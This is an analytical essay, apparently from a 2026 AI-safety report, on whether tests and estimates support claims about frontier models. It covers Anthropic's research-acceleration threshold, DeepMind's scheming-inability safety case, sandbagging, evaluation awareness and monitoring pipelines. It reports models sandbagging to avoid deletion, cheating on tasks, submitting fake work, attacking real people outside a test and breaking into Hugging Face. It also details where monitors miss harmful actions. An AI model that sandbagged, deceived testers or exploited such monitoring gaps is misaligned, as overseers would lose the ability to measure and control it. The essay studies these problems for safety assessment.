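If the rate is 1.9 times the old one, the acceleration is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7, so AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times the old one. Anthropic could still have reached the threshold, because the policy requires only that AI be plausibly responsible for a substantial part of a doubling. If there was a doubling, METR's guess easily meets that condition.

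The figure of 12 is much less relevant to the threshold. A person can write code 12 times faster and still have to wait for a training run, or run many quick experiments that lead nowhere. Anthropic's staff answered informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, by reacting with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The polls also have the weakness METR identified in February, that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them.

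The two numbers might still be consistent. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes how doubled progress could require a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation.

First, researchers mainly improve algorithms, while computing power keeps growing at its old rate. In Anthropic's example, a year of progress at double speed is equivalent to an 81-fold increase in computing power. If computing power still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27, or three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3). Cotra allows for uncertainty and assumes algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast as usual.

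Next, researchers need computing power for their experiments as well as their own time. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

If computing power stays the same, researchers have to work about 4 to 9 times as fast (2² to 3²). Cotra raises this to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner and the remaining ones take more work.

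That is close to the staff's estimate of 12, but the agreement could easily be a coincidence. The result depends heavily on the assumption that work and computing power matter equally. Tripling algorithmic progress would require researchers to be about 5 times as fast if their work had 70% of the weight, and about 39 times as fast if it had 30%. Cotra acknowledges that the estimate of 10 is very uncertain.

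Cotra also concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This is natural if METR's judgement of "about 2" is right, though someone who gave more weight to the 1.4 could reasonably disagree.

### Anthropic's defence

Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In the February review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

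Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up their work.

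This argument is serious because, if the danger is that AI progress is speeding up, publishing the methods behind the speed-up would add to it. The argument is also convenient for Anthropic, since the same details are worth money to its competitors. METR reported the explanation without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". It added that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even full publication might not have settled the matter.

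One way around the problem is to show the evidence to people who don't build AI. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. If legislators kept the report confidential, they could examine the reasoning without revealing it to other laboratories.

The defence of the August wording is that "not yet by a factor of 2" was accurate as a best guess. Anthropic's central estimate was below 2, and the company believed the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. McCandlish wrote in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

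It was a poor risk claim, though, because readers couldn't tell how close the estimate was or that Anthropic thought it might already be over the threshold. Confidentiality is a weak reason for leaving this out, because a competitor can't speed up its research by learning that Anthropic's speed-up is "plausibly above 2". Anthropic also let METR disclose the point in November, which suggests that Anthropic could have disclosed it in August without revealing much.

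### Crossing the threshold on a forecast

Anthropic changed its public position within days of METR's report, while preparing to sell shares to the public. In an amended prospectus filed on November 2, it wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the filing, states that Anthropic had not determined that any current model was over the threshold and was still assessing the data. Anthropic also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight.

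The share sale gave Anthropic mixed incentives. A developer usually benefits from a finding that its model is below a threshold, but faster research also appeals to investors. The disclosure could attract investors as evidence of a technical lead, or worry them as a sign of new safety restrictions to come.

On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic went further and stated that it had met the threshold in its amended S-1, the prospectus it files with the US securities regulator. It wrote that this conclusion was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of its current models.

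The policy allows this, because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. Anthropic could therefore accept that the threshold was crossed without deciding whether the true ratio was 1.9 or 2.1. It could have done the same in August. Its central estimate was just below 2 and it was already seeing signs of acceleration, so it had some reason to expect that the next models would cross the threshold.

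The basis for the finding may still affect what Anthropic has to do next. Anthropic must commission an outside review only for reports on models that cross the threshold. If the crossing depends on future models, Anthropic could argue that a report on its current models doesn't need a review, even though those models are now speeding up its research.

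## Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot scheme

A model that helps build its successors could do great damage if it were scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, even if it had such goals, because it lacked the necessary abilities. The main evidence was the model's low test scores.

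### The argument and its two abilities

Mary Phuong and colleagues made the argument in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025). *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out its two steps:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and at least basic situational awareness.
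2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how its developer uses and monitors it, and its ability to act on that knowledge.

Google DeepMind set the required level of stealth by comparing models with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

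Because severe harm requires both abilities, Google DeepMind only has to show that one is missing. This makes the argument easier to complete but increases the chance of error. Suppose a model has both abilities, and each set of tests has a 10% chance of failing to detect the ability it measures. If the errors are independent, a developer that accepts a low score on either set would wrongly clear the model 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²), while one that requires low scores on both would wrongly clear it 1% of the time (0.1²). If half of each 10% comes from a cause that affects both sets, such as poor elicitation, that 1% rises to about 5%.

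The reviewers also recommend requiring both scores to be low, but for a different reason. They think a model with only one of the abilities could still cause severe harm, for instance if its instructions contained the facts it would otherwise have to work out.

### The scores

In one stealth challenge, the model handled customer support tickets and could resolve more of them by breaking company rules, provided an overseer didn't notice. Testers compared its results with those of people who attempted the same challenge. In most of the situational awareness challenges, the model couldn't finish its task until it noticed and changed a setting in its own environment that was blocking it.

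| | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| **Challenges solved** | 2 of 5 | 2 of 11 |
| **Best results** | About 44% and 35% success, similar to people | 42% success on one challenge |
| **Worst results** | Low success rates on 3 challenges | No success in 50 attempts on each of 8 challenges |

The stealth scores are mixed, and someone who relied on the higher estimate could point out that the model matched people on two of the five challenges. The second step of the argument therefore depends mostly on situational awareness, where the scores were much lower. If a model fails all 50 independent attempts at a challenge, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate there is below about 6%.

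Google DeepMind also looked at how the model failed. The model often didn't reason through its situation or find a credible strategy, and it struggled with long plans. The company concluded that the model was below its threshold for this danger, although the reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case had influenced the decision to release the model.

### What the reviewers objected to

Six people carried out the April 2026 review, each spending about a day a week on it for three months, with little contact with Google DeepMind. They judged that the scores gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model doesn't reliably do what these particular tests require, but only weak support to the claim that matters, that it lacks the tested abilities in real use.

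One reason is that there are fewer distinct tests than there seem to be. Nine of the eleven situational awareness challenges require finding and changing a setting, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. A model could also fail these challenges because it gives up easily or uses tools badly. Of the five stealth challenges, the reviewers think only two meaningfully support the claim, while two others are weak evidence against it.

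The review lists 20 objections to the argument's logic, and Google DeepMind had raised 10 of them itself. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) lists 18 objections to its own safety case, 11 of which concern the inability argument, which it adopted from Google DeepMind. Two of its six authors also worked on the April review, so the papers aren't independent.

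| Objection | Had Google DeepMind anticipated it? |
|---|---|
| The tasks are too narrow | Yes, it noted that they may be too hard or too specific |
| Comparisons with people may not apply | Yes, it noted that the human results were few and noisy, and that models may act faster or face weaker oversight |
| The model may have sandbagged or recognised the tests | Yes, but it didn't check for sandbagging |
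| Tools and memory could add ability | Partly, since it mentioned later improvements in scaffolding |
| Both abilities were measured with the same kind of proxy test | Neither paper credits it with raising this |

The August paper rates the last three as highly serious for the inability argument. Google DeepMind acknowledged the objections but thought the safety case would hold for the near future. It didn't estimate how likely each was to be right, so a reader can't tell whether the remaining risk is 1% or 20%.

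The reviewers also dispute the first step of the argument. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Ordinary oversight failed in both cases, although nobody was hiding anything. These accidents don't show how well a scheming model would do, and Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers treat as severe. But Google DeepMind gave little more than a short paragraph of support for its comparison with employees, so even one good counterexample weakens it considerably.

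The comparison also restricts the argument to settings where somebody oversees the model as closely as a company oversees its staff, which makes it partly a control argument. The August paper points out that a customer gets the model without Google DeepMind's oversight. The customer may also tolerate less harm. The paper's hypothetical robotics company wanted to avoid any death or any loss above $10 million, so evidence that the model couldn't cause a billion-dollar disaster was of little use to it.

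### How sandbagging changes the meaning of a failure

To sandbag, a model has to recognise a test and have some reason to fail it. Unlike most tests, these challenges measure an ability that sandbagging requires, because recognising a test is a form of situational awareness. A model with no situational awareness would fail the challenges, but a model with a great deal of it might also fail them deliberately.

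Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a model has basic situational awareness. A model without it fails the tests 95% of the time. A model that has it fails 10% of the time if it tries, and 95% of the time if it sandbags. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability depends on how likely a capable model would be to sandbag:

| Chance that a capable model would sandbag | Chance that the model has the ability, given that it failed |
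|---|---|
| 0% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 8.5% |
| 60% | 13.8% |
| 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the failure gives the testers no information. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the cut-off at 10%, the low score supports a risk claim as long as the chance of sandbagging is below about 38%. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the low score doesn't support the claim even when the chance of sandbagging is zero.

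Nobody has a good estimate of that chance. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a UK government report, states that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence of them trying to do so spontaneously. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a test in which a model worked out the correct answers, then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, though nobody had told it to preserve itself. The threat of deletion gave the model a motive, so the result shows that sandbagging is possible, but not how common it is in ordinary tests.

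### How often models think they are being tested

Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. These mentions are the easiest sign of test awareness to count, and the counts are often low. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate stayed below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

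A model that rarely mentions being tested may still recognise tests. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), UK AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of interactions, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. But when testers asked the models afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. IAPS gives the same figures for unprompted mentions but different ones for recognition, 80% for Opus 4.6 and 72% for Opus 4.5. In both accounts, recognition rose while mentions fell, so anyone who counted only mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

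Anthropic also uses tools that interpret the model's internal activity to look for evaluation awareness. Drawing on the company's figures, cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that awareness appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% for the earlier Opus 5. In the same post, cheema criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

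A model that believes it is being tested may behave better or worse. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment was tentative and took a couple of days. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied a case of worse behaviour, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the cyber test it was taking. In repeats of the situation, it often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated.

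These experiments measure how a model tends to behave, whereas Google DeepMind's argument is about what a model can do. Most models that recognise a capability test probably still try their best. But recognising the test makes sandbagging possible, so when a model often does so, testers need other evidence that it was trying. Awareness of testing is already affecting assessments of behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model voiced this awareness so often.

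### Checks for a model that isn't trying

One check for sandbagging is to fine-tune (further train) a copy of the model on correct solutions to some of the tasks, then test it on the others. If a few examples raise its score sharply, it probably had the ability already. Such a jump doesn't prove sandbagging, since an honest model may also have needed examples to understand what testers wanted. The reason hardly matters for a risk claim, because the higher score is the better estimate of what the model can do.

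If the score stays low after thorough fine-tuning, the lower estimate becomes much more credible. However, when the test covers a broad ability such as situational awareness, the model may learn the test's format without showing what it could do elsewhere. Fine-tuning on stealth tasks may also teach the model the ability that testers are trying to measure, so they should keep the fine-tuned copy out of use.

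Another check is to read the model's reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confused attempts are better evidence of inability than its scores alone, because a reader can see where it went wrong. This depends on whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A transcript in which the model never mentions being tested is therefore less reassuring for the latest models than it was in 2025.

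Testers can also intervene in the model's internal activity. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that suppressed signs of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases, the model became more likely to misbehave in scenarios built to tempt it. If testers suppressed those signs during a capability test and the score rose, they would have good reason to distrust the original result.

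Finally, testers can compare a score with a prediction based on earlier models or related tasks. Suppose a model's results on ordinary planning and coding tasks suggest that it should pass 40% of a set of stealth tasks, with a standard error of 8 points. A score of 12% would be 3.5 standard errors below the prediction and would need an explanation, while a score of 30% would not need one. This check misses small amounts of sandbagging, and it can't detect any if the predicted score is close to zero. If earlier models sandbagged too, the prediction will be too low.

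None of these methods is reliable enough to use alone. UK AISI compared ten of them in an auditing game, in which investigators look for a problem that someone else has deliberately planted in a model. Testers can use models with planted problems as positive controls, though a model that learned to sandbag by itself may be harder to catch.

### Where a low score still supports a risk claim

A low score on these tests is still useful if the model is also weak on related tasks, shows little sign of recognising tests when asked, and doesn't improve much with fine-tuning. The developer should test the model with the tools and memory it will have in use, and should limit the claim to a stated setting and period. Google DeepMind limited its own claim to immediate successors within four months. Even that limit may be too loose, because developers are trying to increase situational awareness, which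 makes models better at ordinary work.

Gemini 2.5 Pro met some of these conditions. Its failures looked like confusion, and an outside group that tested an early version also found it incapable of catastrophic harm in the runs where it schemed. This evidence reasonably supports the modest claim that the model was unlikely to scheme successfully inside Google DeepMind for a few months. It falls far short of the standard the reviewers mention from other safety-critical industries, a failure probability of about one in a billion. Demonstrating a probability that low by testing alone would take about three billion trials without a failure.

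The argument doesn't work for the most capable models of late 2026. If awareness of being tested shapes a model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, as it appeared to with Mythos 5.2, the model has considerable situational awareness, whatever it scores on tasks about changing settings. The developer would then have to rely on low stealth scores from a model that often knows when it is being tested. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* concludes that inability arguments will probably no longer be viable for such systems, citing the stealth and situational awareness that OpenAI's agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. Developers of these systems should assume that their models have both abilities and base the safety case on controls that would work even then.

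## Claims that a model is useful or reliable enough to deploy

Many controls on a scheming model are themselves AI models, such as monitors that read what another model is doing. A developer that relies on a monitor is claiming that it is reliable enough to deploy, so the careful choice is the lower estimate of the monitor's ability. The same is true of a company that wants a model to do a job reliably. The claim that a model's benefits outweigh its risks is more complicated, because greater ability usually increases both.

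### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

By early 2025, AI models were scoring well on coding benchmarks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) tested whether the models also helped experienced programmers at work. Sixteen programmers, who had spent an average of five years on the open-source projects in the study, completed 246 real tasks that took about two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI features, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

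The programmers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, they still believed that it had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted even larger savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown. For example, the programmers already knew their projects very well, the projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the tools were unreliable. The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The researchers warn that AI might still save a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code. But a company that had relied on benchmark scores or its programmers' opinions would have missed the slowdown.

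### Why the result changed

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools. It had 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **First trial, early 2025** | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| **Second trial, returning programmers** | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
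| **Second trial, new programmers** | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the true saving is probably larger, because people increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to take part, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also put some people off. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports this explanation. It found that AI saved about 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had expected it to shorten substantially, which are the tasks they were most likely to hold back.

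METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models seem to speed programmers up, but that trials timing programmers on individual tasks have become unreliable. Many programmers now run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on any one task is hard to measure.

An estimate that is probably too low can still support a deployment claim, which only needs a lower bound. A company could have relied on the second trial if it had shown a clear speedup even without the most enthusiastic users, but both intervals include a slowdown. The trial is even less useful for a risk claim about AI speeding up research, because the people and tasks missing from it are probably the ones that AI speeds up most.

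Measuring output avoids this problem, but the extra code may be worse or more verbose. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated from this that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. One reason to doubt the assumption is that programmers with AI in the first trial wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast, yet took longer to finish.

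### Finishing a whole job

Programmers can correct a model's mistakes as they go, but a company that wants to hand over a whole job needs to know how often the finished work is acceptable. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on a freelance platform. The projects ranged from architecture and product design to video and data analysis, and half had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compared the model's work with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

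In October 2025, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Other researchers had already found models close to human level on shorter professional tasks such as writing and web research. Mazeika and colleagues consider the two results compatible, because a model that helps with parts of a job may still be unable to do all of it.

The low score soon went out of date. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. A company that rejected AI for this work in 2025 would have had good evidence at the time, but it would have needed to test again within a year.

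Whether a 41.3% success rate is good enough depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 (the median price in the index), an attempt by the model costs $50, and checking the result costs $30. The client spends $80 each time and saves $200 when the work is acceptable, so the break-even success rate is 80/200, or 40%. The client would lose about $48 per project at a 16.1% success rate and gain about $3 at 41.3%.

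This assumes that the client notices bad work, which can be difficult. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its design, and a reviewer could discover this only by opening the model file and inspecting the shape. AI judges also missed bad work. In a trial where they replaced the index's human reviewers, they overstated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8's about two and a half times.

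Results also depend on the test set-up. In the July round, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project, three times the limit for the other models. For a deployment claim, testers should use the tools and budget that the customer will have, since the extra elicitation that suits a risk claim would overstate how well the product performs.

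Partial credit can also make a model look more useful than it is. At the research organisation Epoch AI, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on the staff's own work, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the list of requirements. When Epoch AI tested six models in November, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

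A model can meet most of the requirements across a set of jobs and still complete few of the jobs. If a job has ten requirements and the model has an independent 65% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, so the true figure would probably be higher, though still far below 65%. An employer should rely on the share of jobs completed if one missed requirement spoils the work, and on the share of requirements met if a colleague can easily fill the gaps.

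### Good medical answers and poor decisions

A model can also do well alone but be of little help to the person using it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which researchers at Oxford tested this with 1,298 members of the public. Each participant read descriptions of medical problems, then named a condition that might be responsible and decided what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they liked.

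| | Models alone | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| **Identified a relevant condition** | 94.9% | Less than 34.5% |
| **Chose the right course of action** | 56.3% | Less than 44.2% |

The people using models did no better than the control group on either measure. They often left out important details when they described the problem, and they didn't always follow a correct suggestion.

A more accurate model might hardly help people identify their condition. Suppose people give the model enough information 60% of the time, the model names the right condition 95% of the time when they do, and people accept a correct answer 60% of the time. They end up with the right condition in 34% of cases (0.6 × 0.95 × 0.6). Raising the model's 95% to 100% would increase this only to 36%. A model that asked better questions could increase it much more, but medical exams don't measure how well a model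 asks questions. Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients did not predict the problems that real people had.

The models in the trial are old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out the missing details. A developer who wants to claim that a newer model helps patients should run a similar trial with it, because the 94.9% figure did not measure how well patients would do.

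### Weighing benefits against risks

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its continued development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". It listed benefits such as discounts for charities, tools that more than 10,000 scientists had used in the previous 28 days, safety methods that other companies could copy, and advice to policymakers. It did not estimate the benefits' total value or compare them with a numerical estimate of expected harm.

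Most of these benefits come from Anthropic's position as a leading AI company, not from how well one model does a task, so the report doesn't simply use a high estimate of an ability for benefits and a low one for risks. In biology, however, the two estimates come close to conflicting. Anthropic cited Claude's "significant contributions" to genomics research as a benefit. It also judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel biological weapons, and gave this as a reason for thinking the risk was low.

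A developer may be justified in saying that a model is good at useful work but poor at dangerous work, because the tasks differ. For example, the model may be good at running standard genetic software for a scientist who checks the results, but poor at inventing a dangerous organism. Some skills, however, such as finding relevant papers and planning experiments, are useful for both. A developer that counts those skills as a benefit also has to count them as a risk, or show that its safeguards keep people who would misuse those skills from using them.

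When the same skill produces both the benefit and the risk, even a careful developer shouldn't combine the lower estimate for one with the higher estimate for the other. Suppose the invented model from the earlier sections would do the following amounts of good and harm, in arbitrary units, depending on which test represents its real ability:

| | If test A is right | If test B is right |
|---|---|---|
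| **Benefit** | 100 | 40 |
| **Harm** | 80 | 10 |
| **Net benefit** | 20 | 30 |

Releasing the model does more good than harm whichever test is right. With a 30% chance that test A is right, the expected net benefit is 27. A developer that took the benefit from test A and the harm from test B would get 90, which is far too high. A cautious developer that did the opposite would get −40 and withhold a model worth releasing. Neither combination can happen, because the model can't have both high and low ability at the same skill. If the benefit and harm depended on different skills, either combination could happen, and the developer would have to estimate how likely each was.

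The risks and benefits being compared also have to come from the same activities. Anthropic assessed both the risk that its own models add and the risk if every developer had similar models and practices, but it considered only the benefits it contributes beyond the rest of the industry. Those benefits should be compared with the risk that Anthropic adds, while the industry-wide risk should be compared with the whole industry's benefits.

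A bigger problem is that Anthropic's success may speed up its competitors. Anthropic acknowledged that this effect was hard to quantify and that it wasn't obvious whether faster AI development increases or reduces risk overall. If the effect is large, it could outweigh everything else in the comparison, so the conclusion deserves much less confidence than the list of benefits suggests.

In August, Anthropic again concluded that its work passed the test. Mowshowitz responded that the company obviously couldn't be objective about this. He could see both sides of the argument, though, and thought that much depended on how Anthropic would act in future. The February report also said that the argument might have to rely more on the benefits if risks rose. Until then, the conclusion depended heavily on the risks being low, so a mistake in the risk ratings could make it wrong too. METR had already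 found that the report did not adequately support its low rating for automated research, and in August Anthropic disclosed a mistake affecting the rating for biological weapons.

### A safeguard that didn't cover everyone

From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that Anthropic relies on to block help with biological weapons did not cover contractors who rated and tested its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and had about 133 million exchanges with the models. Nobody at Anthropic noticed the gap for eleven months. The February 2026 risk report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

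Tests of a classifier measure how well it blocks the dangerous requests that reach it, but they can't reveal requests that bypass it. A developer could therefore have excellent test results and a serious gap in coverage. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier and a 10% chance of finding a route that it doesn't cover. The attacker's overall chance of success is about 11%. Improving the classifier to cut the 1% to 0.1% would lower the overall chance only to about 10%, so the developer would do better to look for gaps in coverage.

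Anthropic used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biology. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but all except 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) gives the reasoning that serious help with a weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks.

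This evidence is reassuring, but it relies on another deployment claim, that Sonnet 5 is good at finding misuse. Reading the 62 flagged transcripts shows how many were false alarms, but not how many harmful transcripts the model missed. The deliberate tests could serve as a positive control if Anthropic's staff know which of those transcripts contain dangerous requests, because they could then count how many the model flagged.

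Anthropic said the discovery suggested an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz agreed that this was the main worry. A developer can't measure a gap it hasn't found, but it can lower its estimate of how well its safeguards work and have people who didn't build the system look for parts that no safeguard covers.

Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents inside the company has a similar weakness. One model looks for suspicious actions, a second stage removes likely false alarms, and staff read about 50 of the remaining cases each week. Mowshowitz reports that the second stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two tests it also removed most of the genuine cases. If the first stage caught 95% of harmful actions and the second kept 45% of those, the system would catch about 43%. For some internal traffic, the monitors read only a 0.2% sample, according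 to ai.rud.is, so even a perfect monitor would have a 1 in 500 chance of catching a single harmful action there.

A 43% detection rate may be enough for a model that misbehaves often, because if each attempt had an independent 43% chance of detection, staff would catch at least one of three attempts about 81% of the time. A 43% rate is too low if the first attempt could do irreversible damage, or if the model has learned which actions the monitors miss.

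AI can also help check the developer's claims. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything. The Next Web reports that the model judged one section "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. Staff could check that criticism against the documents, so it was useful even if the model was an unreliable reviewer. The model's answer would have been much less useful if it had found nothing wrong.

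### When caution costs more than a mistake

The lower estimate is not always the safer choice, because withholding a useful model deprives people of its benefits. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5 to invited organizations that defend important software, and released the same model to the public as Fable 5 only when it had broader safeguards. TechSpot reports that the next public version, Fable 5.1, blocks some cybersecurity and scientific work, while approved organizations can use Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions.

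A small hospital or a volunteer software project may not be on the approved list, although it needs to find security flaws as much as a large company does. Attackers may turn to models that anyone can download. According to ai.rud.is, one such model, GLM 5.3, is as capable as Mythos 5. This is an opinion, not a test result, but even a weaker model could give attackers an advantage over defenders who have no model.

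The decision rule already accounts for the harm from holding back a good model, because the cut-off for a deployment claim falls as that harm rises. For the software company that wanted to rely on the invented model, the cut-off was 90%, far above the 30% chance that the model was good enough.

Suppose a volunteer project wants to use the same model in addition to its usual checks. Someone will confirm each flaw it reports before changing the code, so a poor model would waste a few evenings. Going without a good one could leave a serious flaw for attackers to find. If rejecting a good model is three times as bad as using a poor one, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The volunteers should use the model, even though it is probably below the level they would like. The answer would change if they stopped doing their own checks, because they would then miss every flaw that the model missed.

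If the two mistakes are about equally bad, a middle estimate is best. It also suits planning, such as deciding how many people a company needs to fix the flaws a model finds. A middle estimate should give more weight to the test that is more likely to be right. For the invented model, that gives a success rate of about 38% (0.3 × 71.5 + 0.7 × 24), while the simple average of the two scores is about 48%.

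A middle estimate is a poor basis for judging a safeguard against a catastrophe, because overrating the safeguard does much more harm than adding another. For ordinary work, a company may not have to rely on an estimate for long. It can run the model alongside its human reviewers for a month, count the flaws that each finds and the other misses, and then decide which checks it can safely drop.
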